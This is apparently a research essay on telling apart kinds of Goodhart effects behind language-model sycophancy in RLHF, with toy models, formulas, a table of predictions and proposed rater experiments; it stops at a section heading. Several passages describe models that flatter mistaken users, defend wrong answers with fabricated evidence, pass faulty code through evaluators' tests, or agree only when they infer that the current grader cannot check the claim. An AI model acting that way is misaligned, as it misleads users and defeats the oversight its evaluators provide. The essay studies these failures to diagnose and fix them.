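# Experiments that separate regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart effects in sycophancy

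## Sycophancy, human ratings and the Goodhart categories

Sycophancy in a language model means agreeing with or validating a user when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. For example, someone left trash hanging from a tree branch in a public park that had no bins, and asked whether that was acceptable. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT, sided with the visitor. "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable," it replied, adding that it was unfortunate the park had not provided bins. On the discussion site Reddit, the top-voted answer was that visitors should take their trash home, because "the lack of trash bins is not an oversight." The Decoder presented the two answers together, and Fortune (2026) also quoted the Reddit one. The exchange comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues,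 2026), which tested 11 models. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit's readers had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

Agreement is often the right response, so counting agreeing replies is a poor measure of sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope for approval; the reply shifts toward that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or due correction. GPT-4o's answer about the park meets all three, because it gave praise instead of the reason for the missing bins. A reply that comforts a grieving user, or one that changes course because the user has brought new evidence, can meet the first two conditions and still be appropriate.

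Most experiments define sycophancy more narrowly, as responses that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. This is close to the definition in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). It suits experiments because researchers can check the answers. For example, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures how often a model endorses a stance known to be false, leaving out mistakes the model would have made without any hint from the user. However, such tests miss cases like the park. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also points out that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons and need different fixes.

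### From ratings to a policy

The usual route from human judgment to model behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions tolerably. Raters see two of its responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict those choices. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

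P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

If raters pick an agreeing reply over a correcting one 73% of the time, the reward model can fit their choices by scoring the agreeing reply one point higher.

The reward model then replaces the raters, and reinforcement learning trains the policy, the language model, to produce high-scoring responses more often. To limit drift, developers subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, training maximizes the average reward minus KL/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization for reward. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of every response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Best-of-N is a simpler method that draws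 N responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score.

A simple example shows how much either method can amplify a modest preference. Suppose that 20% of the starting model's replies to a mistaken user agree with the mistake, and that every agreeing reply scores exactly one point more than every correcting one. With β at 2, the ideal policy agrees 65% of the time. Best-of-4 agrees 59% of the time and best-of-16 agrees 97% of the time. Optimization here amplifies a preference that the reward model already had. Shapira and colleagues describe the general case the same way, and they trace the preference itself back to the comparisons.

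Commercial training can combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture that includes whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

### Two links where errors enter

This process does not directly optimize for what is good for the user. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: what developers want, such as a correct answer; what human evaluators approve under time pressure; and what the automatic training reward measures. Each of the last two is a proxy for the one before it, and either proxy can introduce errors.

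Their programming experiment gives rough estimates of both. The evaluators mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs in training for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, close to the correlation between evaluators (0.63). Correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human verdicts, so the evaluators were a poor guide to whether a program worked.

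There is good evidence that raters misjudge what is good for the user when answers are sycophantic. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated their answers higher, even though those answers left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports a difference in rated quality of about 9%. The participants were judging advice about a conflict they had lived through or imagined themselves in. A paid rater reading a stranger's conversation has less at stake and may favor agreement less.

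Errors at the other link, between the rater and the reward model, can occur even when raters judge well. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" and notes that the reward model may be unable to fit the preferences or may overfit its sample of them. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one symptom, a policy that repeats rare tokens (fragments of text) because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly, though no rater would have chosen that output. Similarly, if the agreeing replies in a set of comparisons happened to be better written, a reward model might learn to reward agreement even though the raters cared only about the prose.

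Much of the experimental work on over-optimization covers only the link between the reward model and the labels it is trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that their set-up does not directly capture any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

### The four categories

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, split the law into four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave each a simple model. In this section, V is the goal and U is the proxy that someone optimizes in its place.

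Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart the most benign of the Goodhart effects and the hardest to avoid. It occurs because selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the basic model U = V + X, U is a response's score, V is its true quality and X is noise, so a response with a very high U probably has both a high V and a high X. If V and X follow normal distributions around zero with equal spread, a response that scores two points above average is on average only one point better than average. For example, a tired rater might mark up a reply that confirms a user's wrong date for a battle, and selection may then keep that reply partly because of the rater's mistake. If nothing else is wrong, the top-scoring response still has the highest expected quality.

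Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the observed data into a region where the proxy's old relation to the goal no longer holds. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. Height helps in basketball, but at 8′11″ Wadlow needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two routes to this failure. A learned formula may approximate the relationship well over the observed range but badly beyond it, or the relationship itself may change at some boundary. Sycophancy could arise this way if the slightly warmer reply in the training comparisons was usually the more attentive one. The reward model would learn to give warmer replies higher scores, and a policy optimized hard against it would gushingly endorse everything the user says, a kind of text that raters never compared with anything.

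In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. If most users are right about most things, replies that agree with them will tend to be accurate, but training a policy to agree more often does not make its users right.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has different goals and exploits the proxy. In Garrabrant's example, aspiring basketball players might lie about their height. In sycophancy, the agent is a policy that pursues high scores and can tell what its grader is able to check. If the grader knows arithmetic but no chemistry, the policy would correct a user's arithmetic but support the same user's chemistry mistakes with invented references.

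### Why causal Goodhart stays in view

The usual competing explanations for sycophancy are regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart effects. Leaving out causal Goodhart risks misdiagnosing the cause of sycophancy. One reason it is left out may be that Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example.

Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the failure goes away when one only samples cases with a high proxy value and does not intervene to raise it. This suggests comparing best-of-N, which samples, with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy. The comparison is not clean for sycophancy, because best-of-N chooses among replies to a single message whose writer is already right or wrong. Choosing the agreeing reply cannot change that, so the correlation between agreement and accuracy fails under best-of-N as well. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case with this structure,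 in which a regulator overlooks a shared cause of the proxy and the goal and then selects with that cause held fixed. The proxy and the goal lose their correlation, and the failure resembles extremal Goodhart.

An experimenter with only three categories would probably classify such a result as extremal and recommend gentler optimization, which would reduce the effect without removing its cause. The reward model's training data in the example needs comparisons in which the user is wrong, so that the response that agrees with the user is not also the accurate one.

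### Is a shared bias "regressional"?

Manheim and Garrabrant describe regressional Goodhart in two ways. In their introduction, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for "noise". In their formal definition, it also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, whatever that difference consists of. The two descriptions are interchangeable for many purposes, but not for sycophancy, because the suspected error is one that most raters make in the same direction.

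Suppose a rater's score is U = V + bA + ε, where V is the reply's true quality, A is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user, b is the raters' shared bias toward agreement, and ε is each rater's independent random error. Averaging the scores of 100 raters reduces the typical size of ε to a tenth but leaves bA unchanged. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same point in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about the bias caused by stressful working conditions. They argue that independent errors centered on the true preference tend to average out, while a persistent shift in one direction can survive any amount of aggregation. Their paper presents a hypothesis and has no data on how large such shifts are, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on the source of the bias.

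On the broad definition, then, b is a regressional effect because it is part of the gap between U and V, but on the narrow definition it is not. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's treatment of overlooked causes, it could also be extremal. When a proxy has a cause that nobody accounted for, they class the result as worsened regressional Goodhart if that cause is distributed like the assumed error, and otherwise as an insufficient model, which is a form of extremal Goodhart. A leaning that operates only when a user has taken a side, and always in the user's favor, does not look much like random error.

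Two researchers could therefore run the same experiment, find that adding raters does not change sycophancy, and report opposite conclusions about regressional Goodhart. Keeping the broad definition and measuring independent noise and shared bias separately is safer. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a published critique, would drop the regressional category altogether. It argues that a seven-foot basketball player is still better on average than one of 6′3″, so height has not become a worse measure under selection but was imperfect from the start. This is a fair reading of Goodhart's original remark, but it does not help with sycophancy, because an imperfection present from the start is one of the leading possible causes.

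### What makes a policy adversarial?

In Garrabrant's model of the adversarial case, an agent knows which proxy someone is optimizing and acts on that knowledge. Read strictly, the model applies only to a policy that represents its evaluator in some way and would behave differently if that representation changed. Researchers call this behavior reward-seeking.

A weaker reading requires only that training reinforces whatever scored well. If hurried raters accept invented references, invented references become more common, even if the policy has no notion of a rater. Demski and Garrabrant lend this reading some support when they argue that a search through a sufficiently rich space is bound to come across elements that implement adversarial strategies, even without an outside opponent. Findings from Wen and colleagues are also consistent with it. After RLHF, their question-answering model defended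 wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence, and their programming model wrote faulty code that passed the evaluators' own tests. Both models had come to fit their evaluators' weaknesses, but the outputs alone are not enough to determine whether either model represented those evaluators.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to the adversarial category on two further grounds. The first is that the category is too broad to be of much use. The second is that it refers to agents, whereas the regressional and extremal categories (and perhaps the causal one) have statistical definitions, and this mixture makes it hard to prove that the categories are mutually exclusive or exhaustive. The critique concedes that a mixed scheme may be the best anyone can do, and on reflection it accepts the category but asks for subdivisions. In a reply beneath it, Manheim agreed that the adversarial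 case was less clear than the others and added that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

That reply implies that the categories can overlap. If an adversary works by pushing the proxy outside its familiar range, the outcome is both extremal and adversarial, and no experiment can show that it was one rather than the other. Experiments can answer the narrower questions of whether the sycophancy depends on the weaknesses of one particular evaluator and whether it changes with what the policy believes about its grader.

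### Different mechanisms, different remedies

The Goodhart categories help developers decide what to spend money on. Using more raters per comparison reduces independent noise but not a shared bias toward agreement. Correcting that bias requires raters with different habits or a change to the reward, such as the penalty on agreement with false beliefs that Shapira and colleagues derive. New labels on the optimized policy's outputs address extremal effects by giving the reward model data from the region the policy has moved into, but the labels will have the same bias if the same raters supply them.

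The natural response to exploitation is to use evaluators with more time, expertise or better tools. Garrabrant suggests that keeping the proxy secret may defeat an adversary of limited intelligence. Whether secrecy helps depends on which of the two readings of "adversarial" applies. It could work against a policy that uses what it knows about its grader, but not against one that training has already fitted to the grader's blind spots.

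In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that such ratings can favor agreeable responses and that the signal probably amplified the shift toward flattery. Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. A larger trial of the same kind would have measured users' approval more precisely, but with the same bias toward agreement.

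## What each mechanism predicts

Suppose several raters score the same reply to a user who has made a mistake. In a simple model, rater j's score is

U_j = V + bA + c_j + ε_j

As before, V is true quality, A is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the raters' shared bonus for agreement. The new term c_j is the effect of a weakness specific to rater j, such as extra credit for an invented chemistry reference that this rater cannot check. The last term, ε_j, is random noise that would differ if the same rater scored the reply again on another day.

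The competing explanations attribute sycophancy to different terms. Selection on ε_j is regressional Goodhart in the narrow sense. The shared bias bA is regressional only in the broad sense, so it needs separate predictions. An adversarial policy exploits c_j. Extremal Goodhart can occur even when every rater's score is correct, because a reward model can fit those scores and still give the wrong scores to replies unlike any in its training data.

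### Independent noise

Set b and c_j to zero, so that U = V + ε, and let V and ε follow independent normal distributions around zero. For normal variables, the best estimate of V from U is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Since the noise is independent of quality, the covariance is simply Var(V), and the variance of U is the sum of the two variances. Therefore

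E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the same formula and shows that it also holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within narrow bounds.

Suppose quality and rater error each have a variance of 1, and the rater picks the highest-scoring of 16 replies. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. The scores have a variance of 2, and so a standard deviation of 1.41, which makes the average winning score about 2.50. Expected quality rises by half a point for each point of score, so the winner's average quality is about 1.25. A rater with no error would pick a reply with an average quality of 1.77.

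Averaging four raters cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the slope to 0.8. The winner's quality rises to about 1.58, but its average score drops from 2.50 to 1.97. An experimenter looking only at the scores would conclude that the extra raters had made the replies worse.

Stronger selection also helps in this model. With a single noisy rater, the best of 100 replies has an average quality of 1.77, the same as the best of 16 with a perfect rater. The winner's score overstates its quality by 1.77 points, up from 1.25 for the best of 16 with the noisy rater, but average quality never falls as selection gets stronger.

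Garrabrant points out in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that a second proxy with independent error gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's value. If a second rater scores the winners of the best-of-16 contest, their average is 1.25, half their original score. A drop in score after changing the evaluator is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, since noise alone can cause it.

Independent noise in the ratings can explain why selection fails to remove sycophancy, but it is a poor explanation for an increase. Suppose that 20% of a model's replies agree with the user's mistake, that these are on average one point worse than the corrections, and that quality has a variance of 1 within each group. If a perfect rater chose between two random replies, 12% of the chosen replies would agree with the mistake. With a noise variance of 1, the share would be 14%. Greater noise moves the share back toward 20%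 but never above it, provided the noise is equally large for both kinds of reply.

RLHF adds a complication because the raters' noise reaches the policy through a reward model. Any noise that the reward model fails to average out becomes a fixed error, which may by chance favor agreement. A second reward model trained on a separate sample of labels would be equally likely to favor disagreement. An increase in agreement that recurs across many such samples therefore suggests a cause other than noise.

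### A bonus that every rater shares

Now let b be 2 in the same example. Agreeing replies are still one point worse than corrections, but they score one point higher on average. For a panel of m raters, the mean score is

V + bA + (c_1 + … + c_m)/m + (ε_1 + … + ε_m)/m

The variance of the noise and any weakness that only one rater has both shrink to 1/m of their original size. The shared bonus stays at 2.

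With one rater, choosing the better-scoring of two replies raises agreement with the user from 20% to 26%. With a very large panel, agreement rises to 28%. Adding raters makes the sycophancy slightly worse because noise had been masking part of a consistent preference. Independent noise would not easily explain that result.

In the one-rater case, replies become more sycophantic, but their average quality still rises by about 0.3 points because selection also favors the clearer and better-informed replies within each group. An experiment therefore has to measure agreement with mistaken users separately from general quality.

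The one-point advantage for agreement in this example is the reward gap, the mean reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues found a positive gap on roughly 30–40% of the prompts they tested. Their analysis qualifies the prediction that stronger optimization amplifies agreement in two ways. The size of the shift depends on p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's rate of agreement, so the shift is small when the model almost never agrees with a given mistake. Strong optimization can also increase agreement where corrections have the higher average reward, if a few agreeing replies have extremely high rewards.

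### Warmth beyond the training range

Suppose a reply with warmth w has true value w − w²/4. Warmth helps up to w = 2, where the value peaks at 1, but by w = 4 the reply is so effusive that it is worth nothing. Suppose also that the raters judge value correctly but see only replies with w between 0 and 1.

The best-fitting straight line through their scores is about 0.04 + 0.75w. Within the observed range, the line is off by at most about 0.04, so a test on held-out replies of the same kind would show almost no error. At w = 4, the line predicts about 3.04, but the true value is 0. A policy that follows the line improves until w reaches 2 and then gets worse.

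Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. Demski and Garrabrant relate the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it).

Hiring more raters to score the same replies would not move the line, but labeling warmer replies would. If the raters scored replies spread evenly from 0 to 4, the best line would be flat at about 0.67, and the policy would gain nothing from extra warmth. A reward model that could fit a curve would do better and find the peak at 2.

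Fresh labels work here because the raters are right about very warm replies. Manheim and Garrabrant's other form of extremal Goodhart, a change in regime, includes cases where the measurement goes wrong in the extreme region, such as wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they can tolerate. Similarly, a rater who reads short replies closely but skims long ones would give a high score to a long reply that opens by flattering the user. Fresh labels from that rater would repeat the error.

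### Two evaluators with different blind spots

An example of the adversarial case has two evaluators. One can check arithmetic but not chemistry, and the other can do the reverse. Users' mistakes are split evenly between the two subjects. A correction always scores 1. Agreement with a mistake scores 0 from an evaluator who can check the claim and 1.5 from one who cannot. In the score model, V is 1 for a correction and 0 for agreement, and c_j adds 1.5 to agreement in the subject that evaluator j cannot check.

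If only the arithmetic evaluator scores the policy during training, the best strategy is to correct users on arithmetic and agree with them about chemistry, which earns an average score of 1.25. This policy is adversarial only in the weaker sense, since it doesn't need a concept of an evaluator. When the chemistry evaluator scores the finished policy, the average drops to 0.5.

Suppose each evaluator scores a random half of the conversations. A policy that cannot tell who is scoring averages 0.75 for agreeing and 1 for correcting, so it learns to correct everything. But a policy that can tell, perhaps from the wording of the instructions, agrees whenever the current evaluator doesn't know the subject. It averages 1.25 and is sycophantic in half of its conversations.

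These two sycophantic policies can behave identically while the arithmetic evaluator is grading, and the silent switch to the chemistry evaluator lowers both scores to 0.5. An experimenter can separate them by telling each policy that the chemistry evaluator is now grading. The policy trained on one evaluator keeps agreeing about chemistry, while the policy that distinguishes its evaluators starts correcting chemistry and agreeing about arithmetic. The second policy's overall rate of sycophancy stays at one half, so reporting only that rate would hide the change.

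Writers on reward hacking use "adversarial" for both kinds of policy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an agreeable RLHF-trained model as an example of adversarial Goodhart and identifies the training signal as the adversary, which fits the policy trained on one evaluator. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) is closer to the other kind. It studies models trained against imperfect coding tests and measures whether a model can assess its own solution, predict what the tests will accept and identify a way to exploit the gap. An equivalent sycophancy experiment would check whether a model can predict which false claims its grader will accept.

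Manheim and Garrabrant draw a related distinction between cases where an agent already has goals and exploits someone else's metric, and cobra effects, where the person in charge creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. RLHF resembles the cobra story more, since the reward itself pushes the policy toward the evaluator's blind spot.

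### When noise makes quality stall or fall

When quality rises with optimization and then falls, as in the warmth example, researchers often read the pattern as a sign of extremal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the falls in its own experiments mainly to extremal effects, but notes that the noise may instead violate the assumptions behind the regression formula.

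In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out what happens when it does not. They again model the score as quality plus independent noise, and the result depends on how often the noise is very large. Suppose quality g is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and we keep only replies that score at least m, where m is large. A reply of quality g is then kept only if its noise is at least m − g.

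If the noise is exponential with average size 1/λ, a reply of quality g scores above the cutoff m with probability e^(−λ(m − g)). Raising m by one point multiplies this probability by e^(−λ) for every reply, good or bad, so the mix of replies that pass stays the same and their average quality levels off. It levels off at 0.58 if λ is 1, barely above the 0.50 average for random replies, and at 0.81 if λ is 5.

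Power-law noise has a heavier tail than normal noise, so enormous errors are more common. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plots, the chance of noise above x falls in proportion to 1/x^2.5. With this exponent and a threshold of 2, a perfect reply is 5.7 times as likely to pass as a worthless one. At a threshold of 11 it is 1.27 times as likely, and at 101 only 1.03 times. Average quality at first rises with the threshold, but at very high thresholds almost every reply that passes does so because of a huge error, and average quality falls back to that of a random reply. With normal noise, the perfect reply's advantage keeps growing as the threshold rises.

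Selecting hard on a score can still fail when the score correlates highly with quality. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a correlation of 0.99 does not justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14%. Best-of-16 selects roughly the top 6%, which is narrower than this limit.

A boundary can cause the same fall to average quality as noise. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which proxy and goal follow a correlated normal distribution, but only points inside a large circle are possible. Drawing more points and selecting the one with the highest proxy improves both at first. With enough draws, the selected point lies near the part of the circle's edge where the proxy is highest and the goal is only average. Garrabrant classes this as extremal Goodhart, but its curve has the same general shape as the one for power-law noise.

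Heavy-tailed error may not be common in practice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no gain in real value. The policy does this by occasionally producing a reply with a huge error. But when they examined two open reward models, the rewards on ordinary generated text looked approximately normal. They suspected that the declines seen in earlier work came from errors that depend on quality.

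Errors of that kind can cause a fall even without heavy tails. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied the case where the scores of correct and incorrect answers each follow a normal distribution. If correct answers have the higher average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first improves with N and then declines. The incorrect answers catch up at around

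N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, c stands for correct and w for wrong. If correct answers average one point more and have a standard deviation of 1, a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong answers puts the crossover at about 7. Reducing it to 1.25 moves the crossover to about 3,000. The formula gives only a rough scale, but it shows how a small difference in spread could decide whether an experiment sees any decline. Flattering replies might well have the larger spread, if they delight some raters and irritate others.

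Quality can even fall below that of a random choice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to accompany low quality, and optimization drives quality to its minimum. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for normal noise that is largest for bad replies, and in the paper's simulations best-of-N did worse than picking at random. However, in its tests on real answers from several domains with checkable solutions, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

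A steady rise does not rule out heavy tails either. Gui and colleagues simulated one type of mildly heavy-tailed noise for which theory predicts an eventual return to average quality, and performance was still rising at N = 512.

An experimenter therefore cannot identify extremal Goodhart from the shape of the curve alone. They also need to know whether the winning replies lie outside the range of the training data, and whether new raters would score those replies as highly. If the cause is independent noise, having several new raters score the same replies will reveal their true quality, and using larger panels from the start will postpone the decline. In the warmth example, having larger panels rate the original replies would make no difference.

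### Sampling and intervening

Causal Goodhart calls for Garrabrant's separate test, in which the failure disappears when one samples high-proxy cases and does not intervene.

In 100 hypothetical conversations, 80 users are right and 20 are wrong. The starting model agrees with 72 of the users who are right and 4 of those who are wrong, so 88 of its replies are accurate. Agreement is a good proxy for accuracy here. If an experimenter samples only the 76 conversations in which the model agreed, 95% of the replies are accurate. If the experimenter instead trains the model to agree in all 100, accuracy falls to 80%, the share of users who are right.

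The sampling has to be across conversations, which rules out best-of-N. Comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning is also a problem because the two can differ for reasons unrelated to causation. For example, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers a family of rewards whose tails can be heavier than exponential but are lighter than any power law. With these rewards, best-of-N avoids the severe failure that is possible in RLHF with a KL penalty.

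### Predictions for one change at a time

The table shows what the other mechanisms predict when an experimenter makes a single change. The first three changes involve selecting or training the policy again, and their entries describe its sycophancy afterward. An evaluator swap leaves the policy unchanged, so the entries for it describe the policy's score. In the last column, a finished policy receives new information about who is grading it. Fresh labels come from the same raters and are for the optimized policy's own replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* supports the contrast between noise and extremal effects in the fresh-labels column. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, repeated rounds of fresh labels reduce the losses it attributes to extremal Goodhart but leave the regressional loss unchanged. Combinations of changes can produce results that no single column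 predicts.

| Mechanism | More or better raters | Stronger optimization | Fresh labels | Evaluator swap | Changed belief about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Falls, as selection favors corrections more reliably | Falls slowly; heavy-tailed noise can return it to the starting rate | Little change, apart from the benefit of having more labels | Drops toward true quality for agreeing and correcting replies alike | No change |
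| Shared bias | No fall with more of the same raters, and perhaps a slight rise; falls with raters who lack the bias | Rises wherever the reward gap is positive | No fall | Agreement still scores well with similar raters, but not with an unbiased evaluator | No change |
| Extremal | No change if they score only the original replies | Rises once replies leave the range of the training data | Falls, unless the raters also misjudge extreme replies | Drops if the new evaluator judges extreme replies correctly | No change |
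| Adversarial by selection | Falls where the new raters can detect the mistake | Rises as the policy fits the evaluator's weakness | No fall, because the same weakness affects the new labels | Drops if the new evaluator lacks the weakness | No change |
| Adversarial by modelling the evaluator | Falls where the policy expects detection, and may move to other subjects | Rises if the policy can tell what its evaluator will miss | No fall while the evaluator's weakness remains | Drops if the policy does not know about the swap | Changes in amount or in subject |

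## Varying the noise, expertise and independence of raters

If raters' errors cause sycophancy, changing the raters should change it. To test this, an experimenter keeps the prompts, the candidate replies and the optimizer fixed and varies only the labels. In one arm, the experimenter flips a random share of the labels. Other arms vary how many raters judge each pair, whether they know the subject, how much time they have, and whether the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. The experimenter trains a reward model on each arm's labels, trains a policy with each reward model, and compares how often the policies agree with false beliefs in new prompts. The experimenter also separately measures how often the policies agree with users who are right, because a policy that contradicted everyone would never agree with a false belief.

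Better raters will have little to correct unless many of the candidate replies agree with a user's mistake. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) gave a model trivia questions from users who had said they believed a wrong answer. The model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, and it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. The researchers calculated that optimizing it against a judge that rewarded agreement would raise this error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge's scores on 256 answers drawn from the original model left the error rate above 33%, because about 97% of those answers were already right. Correcting its scores on 256 answers from a sample in which half were wrong lowered the error rate to 2.1%. An experimenter who hired experts to label only the original model's answers would wrongly conclude that expertise hardly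 matters.

### Which way the raters lean

Before training anything, an experimenter can examine the labels. Shapira and colleagues point out that only mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can create a reward gap between agreement and correction. For each mixed pair, they take the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing reply and convert it into the reward difference that would produce it. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these differences. With the Bradley–Terry formula, it is

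B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the formula describes the raters exactly and labels are unlimited, agreement gets a higher average reward than correction when B is positive and a lower one when B is negative.

B can be negative even when raters usually choose agreement. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is outstanding. The agreeing reply then wins 54% of the time overall, but B is about −0.1. Predicting the reward gap from the win rate alone would give the wrong sign.

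Estimating B takes many raters per pair. If all five raters of a pair choose the correction, the observed P is zero and the formula gives minus infinity, so the experimenter has to add raters or smooth the estimates.

The Bradley–Terry formula may also fit real preferences badly. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap is still positive if B exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is about 0.22.

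### Random label flips

Flipping labels is the cheapest arm because it needs no new raters. If raters prefer a reply with probability P and the experimenter flips a share q of the labels, the new probability is

P′ = q + (1 − 2q)P

In the earlier example, a one-point reward gap raised agreement with mistaken users from 20% to 65%. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers the agreeing reply's share of the raters' choices from 73% to 64% and the reward gap to 0.57, so the ideal policy agrees only 44% of the time. The noise makes the policy less sycophantic in this case, but if the raters had preferred corrections by the same margin, the flips would have raised agreement from 3% to 7%.

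In both cases, the flips act like weaker optimization even though the optimizer is the same, because they shrink the differences between rewards while β stays fixed. Rescaling the rewards to the same spread in every arm would remove both effects in this example. An experimenter could also adjust for optimization strength by comparing policies at equal KL divergence.

Flipping labels can reverse the sign of B because it shrinks strong preferences more than weak ones. In the example with one outstanding correction, flipping 20% of the labels moves the 60% preference to 56% and the 1% preference to about 21%, so B rises from −0.1 to about +0.08. A reward model trained on these mixed pairs would give agreement the higher average score, and gentle optimization would make the policy slightly more sycophantic than its starting model. Random noise alone normally cannot push sycophancy above its starting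 rate, but it can when the raters' resistance to sycophancy comes from a few strong preferences. Computing B before and after the flips would show whether this has happened.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly flipped labels in several preference datasets used to train reward models. Up to a point, the models performed as well as before on held-out comparisons and a standard benchmark, but they became less confident, with their predicted probabilities falling toward 50%. This happened sooner for some datasets than for others. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowdworkers' choices, was among the early ones.

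An arm with no added flips still contains noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people checked 100 random pairs from HH-RLHF and judged 13 to be mislabeled and 18 to be ties. Natural noise is also less evenly spread than random flips. The 2026 paper reports that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, which probably include many where the user's mistake is hard to spot. Natural noise could therefore affect sycophancy even if random flips did not.

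A more informative arm would flip the same number of labels, but always toward the more sycophantic reply. Min and colleagues built such a dataset by flipping 4.17% of 15,000 HH-RLHF labels, or about 625. They trained a reward model on it and tested whether influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model's errors, could find the flipped labels. Given one flipped and one untouched label, the method ranked the flipped one as more suspicious about 71% of the time. For labels flipped toward longer replies, the figure was 80%. Reversing the most suspicious labels and retraining made the reward model more accurate on pairs where the better reply was helpful and not sycophantic. The study did not train a policy. Training one policy on these labels and another on labels with 625 random flips would separate the effect of a shared bias from that of noise at the same error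 rate.

### More raters, better-informed raters and slower raters

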